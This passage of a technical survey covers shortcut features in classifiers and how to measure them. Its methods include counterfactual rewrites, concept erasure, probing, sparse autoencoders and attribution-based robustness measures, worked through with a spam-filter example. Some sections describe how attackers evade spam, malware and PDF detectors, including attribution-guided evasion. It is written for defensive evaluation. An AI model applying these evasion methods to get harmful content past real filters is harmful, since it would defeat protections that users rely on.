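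On MNLI, the best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. This supports the finding that BERT relied on shared words, because HANS tests for that shortcut and the researchers didn't use HANS to choose the patterns.

They also ran the first stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to help train it. Its answers are marked as chosen or rejected. In one part, answers of over 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In the safety part, answers that used a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information had 161 times the odds of being chosen. The researchers didn't test a reward model, so these results show only correlations in the benchmark.

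### What else the edit changes

A language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues measured how much this matters for reward models in *RATE* (2024). In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch whether it began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although it was told to change nothing else.

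One review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. After the rewrite it began with a consonant and scored −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to cost 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. It still scored −5.6. If R is the reward, comparing the two rewritten versions gives

R(rewritten twice, vowel) − R(rewritten once, consonant) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

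Both versions had lost their typing errors, so the errors no longer affected the comparison. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero as they added more.

The correction works if the side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. This won't always be true. For example, adding office talk to an email makes it longer and removing it makes it shorter, so a second rewrite wouldn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the length.

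Reber and colleagues found that the apparent bias of several leading reward models toward long answers shrank greatly when they compared rewritten versions instead of averaging the scores of long and short answers.

UNMASK compares each original with a single rewrite, so it lacks this protection. A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern, but this doesn't rule out other changes.

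The rules for detecting a feature can also miss some forms of it. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava, a sentence says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version says that they "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". The negation rule matches "no" and "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as removed. If the model responds to negation in general, edits like this will understate how strongly it does so.

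The same edit also removed three other patterns. When several patterns occur together, UNMASK normally removes them all and credits the full change in probability to each one. A pattern that the model ignores could therefore pass the test because the edit also removed one that the model does use. For this reason, Ravuru and Srivastava treat each figure as an upper limit on what a single pattern contributes.

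Some shortcuts, including topic and style, can't be written as a simple rule. For example, a spam filter might trust any email that reads as if an accountant wrote it, and no short line of code would detect that style. Researchers can look for such features in the model's internal activations instead.

### Removing a sign and adding one

A removal test on legitimate mail shows how the classifier responds when an honest sender leaves out the business words. A spammer would instead add those words to spam, which can have a very different effect.

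The earlier filter passes any message containing "invoice" or "agenda". If most legitimate mail contains both words, removing "invoice" rarely changes the result, so the word seems hardly to matter, but adding it to spam always gets the spam through. Another filter might accept only messages that contain business words and come from a reputable sender. Removing the words blocks legitimate mail, so the removal test shows a large effect, but a spammer with a bad reputation gains nothing by adding them.

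Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measured how necessary and how sufficient individual words are for the predictions of hate speech classifiers. A word's necessity is the probability that changing it reverses the prediction. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding it to a text that lacks it produces the prediction, which is what an insertion test measures. To estimate sufficiency, they kept the word and had a language model replace other parts of the sentence with text typical of harmless comments.

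In one classifier, they compared two words for groups of people.

| | "Women" | "Muslims" |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Sufficiency | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Neutral or friendly sentences wrongly flagged | 2% | 78% |

A removal test would have scored the two words about the same. Only sufficiency showed that one of them could trigger the classifier almost by itself. Across the six classifiers in the study, higher sufficiency generally went with more false alarms.

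Reber and colleagues make the same distinction for reward models. They separately estimate the effect of removing an attribute from answers that have it and the effect of adding it to answers that lack it, and they report that the two effects can differ substantially.

Removing a feature is the right test when the attacker wants to avoid being flagged for it. In CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points. The reviewer judged that 49 of 50 audited edits to comments had kept the correct label. If that holds for the toxic comments, commenters could be just as unpleasant and get a much lower predicted probability of "toxic" by choosing other words.

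To test whether a classifier relies on features that make a message look innocent, an engineer needs to insert those features into a message that should be flagged and see whether the classifier's score changes. For example, a language model can write office talk to add to a sales pitch, and a person or a second model can check that the pitch still works.

### Averaging over the edits

If editing a feature changes the prediction, a defender can make the edits part of the classifier. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have a second model produce a version of each input with every possible value of the feature. The classifier scores them all, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

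f(x) = Σ wₛ M(xₛ).

Here xₛ is the input edited so that the feature has value s, M is the classifier's estimate, and the weights wₛ add up to 1.

Suppose a filter gives a spam message a 90% probability of being spam without business words and 20% with them, and gives a legitimate message 40% and 2%. If only the spammer adds the words, the filter wrongly rates the legitimate message as more likely to be spam, at 40% against 20%. Averaging each message's two probabilities with equal weights gives 55% for the spam and 21% for the legitimate message, regardless of who used the words, so the spammer gains nothing by adding them.

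Matton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any fixed weights rank inputs as well as the best possible classifier that ignores the feature. The main assumption is that, among messages with the same label, the feature is unrelated to the real evidence. The classifier's log-odds for an edited input are then the ideal log-odds plus

λ(s) = log [P(s | spam) / P(s | legitimate)],

which is the same for every message. Averaging over the values of s therefore can't change the order. It can make the probabilities themselves inaccurate, so the engineer may need a new threshold.

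The experiments covered six language models and two tasks. In the first task, models classified solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the second, they classified biographies as describing an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. In the training data, one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed this correlation. The results are average AUCs, using a procedure that chooses between equal weights and weights based on the probability the model assigns to each version.

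| | Ordinary prediction | Averaged over edits | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, trained with the shortcut | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupation, trained with the shortcut | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Mathematics, no extra training | 0.113 | 0.609 | |
| Occupation, no extra training | 0.762 | 0.792 | |

The method substantially improved models that had learned a strong shortcut, without retraining them. It helped only a little for occupation without extra training, where the shortcut did less damage.

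This test would be harder to run on a spam filter. The opinions in the mathematics task were fixed sentences that a simple program could swap, but office talk can be worded in many ways, and an editor may miss some of it. Office talk is also related to what a message is about, which violates the test's main assumption. Each message needs several edits and several runs of the classifier, which adds up to a lot of computation for a service that handles billions of emails. The defender also still has to name the feature in advance.

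## Probing and erasing features inside the model

A filter that is more likely to accept emails written in an accountant's style must represent that style somewhere. A neural network turns each email into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer turns its list into a decision. An engineer can look for the style by comparing the activations for accountants' emails with those for other emails.

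The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from another model's activations. The engineer records the activations for, say, 1,000 emails by accountants and 1,000 by other people, then fits a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. If it does much better than chance on new emails, the activations encode the accountants' style.

### Encoded but not used

A network can encode a property that plays no part in its decisions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still predict the tense of new sentences from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy was 80% to 83% for networks trained on the same number of ordinary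 pairs.

Most of this information came from the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word), which the networks took from a model trained earlier on other text. When networks started with random embeddings, probes for tense reached only 60% to 63%. A spam filter built on a pretrained language model will likewise inherit a lot of information it may never use.

An engineer also learns little from a failed probe, because the activations may encode the property in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

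### Removing a direction

In causal probing, the engineer removes the property from the activations, lets the network finish its calculation and checks whether the decision changes. The removal step is called concept erasure.

A linear probe multiplies the activations h by weights w and adds up the results, which gives w·h. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If w has length 1, the engineer can remove that direction by computing

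h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Now w·h′ is zero for every email, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them.

Suppose a filter's activations are two numbers. The first is positive if a message contains business words, and the second is positive if it contains a sales pitch. The filter subtracts the first from the second and blocks the message if the result is above zero. A spam message with both has activations h = (2, 1), so it scores 1 − 2 = −1 and gets through. A probe for business words finds the direction w = (1, 0). Removing that direction from h gives h′ = (0, 1), which scores 1, and the filter blocks the message. The decision changed, so the filter was using business words. A filter that used only the second number would have scored the message 1 both times.

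Real networks have hundreds of activations per layer and usually spread a property over many directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the removal, a method they call iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too.
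4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.

"Null It Out" tested INLP on word embeddings, removing information about whether a word was associated with men or women. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly before the removal, but was right only 49.3% of the time after 35 rounds. A small neural network still got 85.0% right, because INLP hides a property only from linear models. That is enough if the engineer applies INLP just before a final layer that computes a weighted sum. If the engineer applies it earlier in the network, later layers might still recover the property.

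### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. Any damage to the activations could make the predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT could see the words it was predicting, and it predicted 94% of them correctly before any directions were removed.

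| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

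The last row shows why a probe alone isn't enough to establish that a model uses a feature. A probe correctly identified whether a word started a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing this information didn't make BERT's predictions worse. Across all six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, there was almost no relationship between how well a probe could detect a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

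The best evidence that BERT uses a property is for the 12 parts of speech, because removing that information damaged its predictions a lot, while removing random directions did little damage. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical roles, but the table supports this only weakly. Erasing grammatical roles meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many random directions also ruined its predictions.

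They also checked whether the erasure had damaged other information, by giving BERT the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retraining the final step. Accuracy recovered to over 92% for most properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so erasing grammatical roles must have removed other information too.

### Erasing with a smaller edit

INLP removes so many directions partly because it looks for them one probe at a time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the embeddings less.

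Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest edit that does the job. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. To hide business words from linear probes, an engineer therefore only has to make the average for messages with the words equal to the average for messages without them. The edit that does this with the least change to the activations is

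r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property, LEACE removes a single direction.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing the property from one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 directions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11. They also erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a larger language model, and measured its prediction error in bits per byte of text. The error was 0.69 both before the edit and after a random erasure of the same size. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, an older method. Someone using only SAL would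 have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

### Probes pick up whatever goes with the property

In the two-number example, the probe found exactly the right direction, (1, 0). In real mail, messages with business words mostly lack a sales pitch, so a probe for business words may also give some weight to the absence of a pitch. Suppose it finds (0.8, −0.6) instead, and the filter ignores business words entirely, using only the second number and blocking a message if that number is positive.

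| Message | Original activations | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, without business words | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| Spam, with business words | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Legitimate, with business words | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.24, 0.32) |
| Legitimate, without business words | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1.2, −1.6) |

Removing the correct direction leaves every decision unchanged. Removing the tilted one makes the filter block the two messages with business words and pass the two without them. It then gets the two common kinds of message wrong, so its accuracy falls sharply. The erasure created this reliance on business words, but an engineer would conclude that the filter had relied on them before.

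Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the property's own features predict it perfectly, because the correlated feature can give the probe a larger margin on the cases nearest its boundary. A similar bias toward large margins led Puli and colleagues' model to rely on an unreliable number when a perfectly predictive one was available.

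Kumar and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training classifiers on data in which the property never varied, so the classifiers couldn't have learned to use it. They then applied INLP, which should have made no difference. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the property was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used for the probes, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy.

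Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words and the property to erase was sentence length, so the researchers could measure reliance on it by editing the sentences. At one level of correlation, by the time INLP had begun to hurt accuracy, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

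Elazar and colleagues' random-direction control helps little here, because a random direction is unlikely to align with the sales pitch the way a tilted probe systematically does.

LEACE has a related problem because it equalises averages over the whole dataset, a limitation that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts with equalising them within each label. Suppose 90% of messages with business words are legitimate and 90% of those without are spam. After the erasure, let L be the average activation for legitimate mail and S the average for spam. If business words no longer affected the average within either label, equal overall averages would require

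0.9L + 0.1S = 0.1L + 0.9S,

and so L = S. The erasure would have wiped out the average difference between spam and legitimate mail. If it didn't, business words must still make a difference within at least one label. Proxy features correlate with the label by definition, so a defender will always face this choice.

Training the probe on spam alone reduces the problem, because the label then can't vary with the property. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar when they erased gender from biographies, training the probe in each round on people in a single profession.

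### How reliable is an erasure?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. Completeness (C) is how thoroughly an intervention changes the property it targets, and selectivity (S) is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. Both run from 0 to 1. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. To measure completeness and selectivity, the researchers trained separate probes on data in which the properties were uncorrelated.

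One study tested six methods on BERT. The first property was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The second was whether a different noun just before the verb is singular or plural, like "keys" in "the boy with the keys". These are four of the results for the last layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activations to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
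| FGSM | Does the same with a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

After a perfect removal, the checking probe would give singular and plural a 50% chance each. A completeness of 0.33 means the probe still gave one of them about an 83% chance on average. In layers 1 to 9, methods with nonlinear probes were the most reliable, so no single method was best throughout the network.

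AlterRep used the same probes as INLP but scored far higher. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because AlterRep's altered activations resemble those of real sentences. Changing "boy" to "boys" makes a singular subject plural, but no edit can remove the subject's grammatical number, because every English noun has one. The checking probes weren't trained on activations like those INLP produces, so INLP's low score may partly reflect errors by those probes. In the spam example, setting the first number to −2 imitates a message without business words, while setting it to 0 may not match any real message.

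### Defining a feature by examples

An engineer can also nudge the activations instead of erasing features. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed this method, called TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It is the concept activation method that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

The engineer collects examples of a concept, such as accountants' emails, and some random emails, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations. The probe's direction v is the concept activation vector. For each email x, the engineer then calculates how fast the score for a class k rises as the activations move in that direction:

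S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the email's activations and hₖ turns activations into the score. The TCAV score is the share of emails in the class for which S(x) is positive. Because even a random set of examples produces some direction, Kim and colleagues retrain the probe, typically 500 times with different random examples, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5.

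The researchers tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. They trained four networks on images whose captions had different error rates. To find out whether a network relied on the picture or the caption, they removed the captions and checked its accuracy. TCAV's scores closely followed these results for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty online workers who looked at attribution maps correctly picked whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time.

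Thirty photographs were enough to define some concepts, so TCAV is practical for a style that no rule can capture. But its score counts only the direction of each effect, not its size, so a concept that barely matters can score as high as one that determines every prediction. Like other probes, the vectors also pick up correlated properties. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because chief executives wear suits.

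### Splitting activations into parts

Probes and TCAV both require a suspect. A sparse autoencoder doesn't, because it splits activations into many candidate features without anyone naming them first. It rewrites each list of activations x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a direction the autoencoder learned, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the input activates it, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part left over. Training makes ε(x) small and penalises the total activation, so only a few features are active for any one input. An engineer can read the texts that activate a feature most, guess what it stands for, and switch it off by setting fᵢ(x) to zero.

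In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used this to repair a classifier that had learned a shortcut. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women.

The researchers estimated how much switching off each feature would affect the classifier and found 67 features that mattered. They inspected these by hand, looking at the texts that activated each one and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and switched off all 55. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

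| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the second column, 50% would mean that the output was unrelated to gender. The classifier was retrained on the same one-sided biographies, yet it was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. Splitting the activations was essential, because hardly any of the network's individual neurons made sense to a reader, and switching off 55 neurons chosen with the help of the balanced data raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

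This is good evidence that a person can remove a shortcut without labelled counterexamples, but weaker evidence that a person can discover one, because the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the data and knew it was there. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a shortcut in that remainder would stay hidden.

Later autoencoders do better at this kind of editing. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and improved on a general-purpose one. Researchers have also turned the experiment into a benchmark. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new training method consistently beat the standard one on this benchmark for the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia. But the benchmark specifies which attribute to remove, so a high score doesn't show that the autoencoder would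 reveal a shortcut nobody suspected.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best at finding unknown concepts. For known concepts, simpler tools usually work better. In one evaluation they cite, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. Unlike a probe, however, an autoencoder can produce a list of concepts to consider.

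Their successful examples include finding which concepts predict whether people engage with a news headline. This shows that autoencoders can find correlations in data, but not that they can find what a particular classifier relies on. An engineer could adapt this by looking for features that predict the classifier's decisions instead of the true labels, and then switching off the most promising ones.

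*BlueGlass* (2025) comes closer to an unprompted discovery. It applied a sparse autoencoder to Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in photographs, and people looked at the 64 image regions that most strongly activated each feature. One feature responded strongly to hands, which *BlueGlass* describes as an apparent spurious correlation. The detector may have learned that certain objects tend to appear in people's hands. However, like a successful probe, the feature's response shows only that the model encodes hands. Showing that the model relies on them would require switching the feature off, or adding hands to photographs, and checking whether the detections change.

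The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is promising but limited. For a convincing test, researchers would plant a shortcut, ask people who don't know about it to inspect the autoencoder's features, and count how often they find it. Adebayo and colleagues ran nearly the same test on attribution maps.

### From an activation to an attack

An engineer can set an activation to zero, but a spammer can only edit the message, and there may be no edit that produces the activations the engineer tested. To show that spammers could exploit a feature, even one the filter clearly relies on, the engineer has to find an edit that changes the feature, check that the filter's decision changes with it, and estimate how much money and effort the edit takes. The edited message must also still work as a sales pitch. Ravuru and Srivastava avoid part of this work because they state each suspected shortcut as a rule about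 the text, so the engineer already knows what to edit.

For the accountant style, the engineer could have a language model rewrite blocked sales pitches as an accountant might, then run them through the filter while recording the feature. If the feature rises and the messages get through, a spammer could probably do the same just by having a model rewrite their messages. If the feature doesn't rise, the filter may be responding to something in real accountants' emails that the imitations lack, such as a long thread of earlier replies. The engineer would then have to find out how easily a spammer could fake that.

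## Which measurements predict successful attacks

An engineer may already have several measurements of the same filter, such as the weight on business words, their attribution scores, worst-group accuracy, and the flip rate from an insertion test. A realistic attack usually takes longer than any of these because someone has to search for good edits and check that each edited message still works. If one of the quicker measurements predicted how successful attacks would be, the engineer could skip much of that work.

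### What there is to predict

Researchers score attacks in several ways, and the scores can disagree. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, use the hardness of evasion, which is the lowest cost of getting an input past the classifier, averaged over malicious inputs. For one input x, the lowest cost is

min c(x′, x), over all x′ with g(x′) < 0.

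Here x′ is an altered version of x, c is the cost of the alteration, and g is the classifier's score, which is negative for inputs it accepts. For yes-or-no features, c often counts the changes, such as the number of words a spammer adds. Other studies set a limit on c and report the share of inputs that get past the classifier.

Suppose an engineer finds the fewest added words that get each of four spam messages past two filters.

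| Filter | Fewest words for each message | Average | Success with up to 3 words | Success with up to 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

Both filters have the same hardness of evasion, but which is safer depends on how many words a spammer can add without spoiling the sales pitch.

Neither score shows whether one trick works on many inputs. If the same four words get every message past filter B, the spammer only has to find them once.

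### Spreading the weight

A classifier that relies on only a few features should be easy to evade, because an attacker has to change only those few. Zhang and colleagues describe a measure of this for weighted sums, called weight evenness:

E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(d)].

Here d is the number of features, and F(k) is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that the k heaviest features carry. E is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when one feature has all the weight. Suppose four words count toward a message being legitimate, with weights of 7, 1, 1 and 1. Then F(1) to F(4) are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so E = ⅔ × (4 − 3.4) = 0.4. A spammer who needs 5 points can get them by adding the heaviest word. If each word had a weight of 2.5, E would be 1 and the spammer would need two words.

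Engineers often shrink a spam filter's vocabulary to make it faster. Zhang and colleagues warn that a smaller vocabulary may let a spammer evade the filter with fewer changes to a message, even if accuracy on ordinary mail stays the same.

Many classifiers have no single weight for each feature, but an engineer can instead measure how evenly their attributions are spread across features. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) tested whether this evenness predicts robustness. They trained five classifiers on two large collections of Android apps, using features such as the permissions an app requests. One classifier, Sec-SVM, limits the size of each weight. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew each classifier completely and could add features to malware but not remove any.

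Evenness was strongly correlated with robustness when calculated from integrated gradients or from the gradient multiplied by the input, but the plain gradient did not give a reliable indication of robustness. Calculating evenness is much quicker than running a full attack, since it can take a single gradient per app, while an attack can take thousands of steps per app.

Two of their examples suggest that evenness is better for comparing classifiers on one app than for comparing apps. The attacker had to add 39 features to get a Plankton malware sample past Sec-SVM, compared with 31 for a classifier with less even attributions. But adding 31 features was also enough to get a FakeInstaller sample past Sec-SVM, although its attributions were more even than those for Plankton (73% against 63%).

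The gradient multiplied by the input worked, which is a little surprising because it gives no credit to features that an app lacks, and those are the ones this attacker adds. The link may be indirect, since a training method that limits every weight evens out the contributions of the features already in the app and also limits how much any added feature can help the attacker. With only five classifiers, one of them designed to spread its weights, it is hard to say whether evenness would predict robustness elsewhere.

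Evenness also doesn't account for differences in how much each feature costs to change. The two-feature spam filter, with weights of 3 for sender reputation and 1 for business words, has an evenness of 0.5. Giving both features a weight of 2 would raise this to 1, but it would also shift weight onto business words, which are cheap to fake. With the earlier costs of 90 and 1, the rise in score that a spammer would get, weight squared over cost, would go from 1.1 to 4.0 points.

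### Attributions as a guide for attackers

Attackers can also use attributions. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) attacked eight models. Five classified Windows programs by what they did when run, two classified them by properties of the program file, and one recognised handwritten digits. The attacker first changed features without knowing which way each one pushed the prediction, then used LIME or SHAP to find the features that supported the correct label and changed only those.

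The guided attack lowered accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. The table shows five of the eight models. Its last column gives the share of changes in the unguided attack that, according to the explanations, supported the correct label and so worked against the attacker.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | After unguided attack | After guided attack | Wrong-way changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
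| Logistic regression, program behaviour | 95% | 21.8% | 0% | 38.9% |
| Random forest, program behaviour | 96% | 18.6% | 0% | 60.7% |
| LightGBM, program files | 97.3% | 56.1% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Neural network, program files | 93% | 12.1% | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| Neural network, digits | 99.4% | 33.1% | 24.7% | 49.4% |

Attributions clearly helped the attacker choose what to change, but they were much worse at ranking models by risk, which is what an engineer needs when deciding which one to deploy. Amich and Eshete call the random forest the most robust to changes in single features, because most of the unguided changes to its inputs were wrong-way ones. Yet its accuracy under the unguided attack fell to 18.6%, while LightGBM, with few wrong-way changes, kept an accuracy of 56.1%. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the share of wrong-way changes and accuracy under the unguided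 attack is only about 0.2.

The two rankings agree better among the five models of program behaviour. But the guided attack reduced all five to below 2% accuracy, so there were almost no differences between them to predict. A ranking based on a weak attacker may be useless once the attacker improves.

The random forest results also show that an attacker can succeed with poor explanations. The guided attack succeeded every time, even though 51% of its changes to the inputs still counted as wrong-way afterwards. LIME had picked all of these changes as helpful. Amich and Eshete changed only feature values, so they didn't check whether the altered malware would still run.

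A newer study of images also found that attributions can help an attacker. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) compared an attack guided by SHAP with a standard one that uses only the direction of each pixel's gradient. The SHAP attack fooled the model more often on three of four datasets (for example, 73% against 52% for animal faces) but less often on photographs of cats and dogs (89% against 98%). The comparison is rough because the researchers judged by eye how strong each attack could be before people would notice it.

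### Resisting small changes by relying on proxies

Another candidate is robustness to small changes in the input, which researchers often improve through adversarial training. An algorithm finds the small change to each training example that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the altered examples. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on proxies.

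They started with a linear regression in which the outcome depends only on some core features, while other features, the proxies, are merely correlated with the core ones. An attacker can change the input by a total amount ε. Moayeri and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, adversarial training then minimises

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)².

Here θ is the list of weights, σ² is the ordinary average squared error, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The formula for the size of the weights, ‖θ‖, depends on how one measures the attacker's changes. If one measures the changes with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), one measures the weights the same way.

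Suppose a model puts a weight of 1 on one core feature, so its weight vector has length 1. If a proxy almost always equals the core feature, the model can put a weight of ½ on each and make nearly the same predictions. The length is then √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, so the same attacker can move the output about 29% less. Training will therefore shift weight onto the proxy.

The result is different if the attacker can change every feature by up to ε (an L∞ attack). The size is then the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 whether or not the model uses the proxy. But if the proxy's values are three times as large, a weight of ⅙ has the same effect as ½ did, and the sum falls to 0.67. The model therefore relies more on a proxy with large values, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

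Splitting the weight equally also gives the model a perfect evenness score, so a high score can reflect more reliance on proxies. An equal split may protect well against an attacker limited to small changes, but a spammer can type as many business words as they like.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image networks. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class or from random classes and compared accuracy. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks and five of the ten trained against L∞ attacks had a larger accuracy gap than ordinary networks. One network lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random-class backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. On Waterbirds, all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds than their ordinary counterparts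 did.

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which could explain some of their poor results. To check, the researchers compared the networks' results on two harder versions of the ordinary test. The networks lost about as much accuracy as their ordinary scores would suggest on images with noise or blur, which leave the background correlation intact, but they lost more than expected on photographs of objects in unusual household settings.

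They also tinted small training images with a colour that predicted the class. When the tint still matched the class in the test images, networks trained with a stronger correlation between tint and class were more accurate under attack. So a good score against small pixel changes can come partly from a proxy, and the network would still be vulnerable to someone who can change the whole tint. Neuhaus and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the network in their table that resisted small pixel changes was the one most easily fooled by photographs of the proxy alone.

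### Hardening against impossible attacks

A simulated attacker can also make changes that real attackers can't. A program that edits feature values can switch off conserved features, which real attackers have to keep, such as the link in an email meant to infect the reader with malware.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies how much this matters for detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, classify a file by its structure, such as whether it contains an object that runs when someone opens the file. PDFRate uses the file's content and metadata, such as how often certain keywords appear. The researchers tested two versions of PDFRate, one that uses the actual numbers and one that records only whether each number is zero.

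They attacked the detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDF files. It runs each variant on an isolated computer to check that it still behaves maliciously, then keeps the most promising ones and changes them again. They measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

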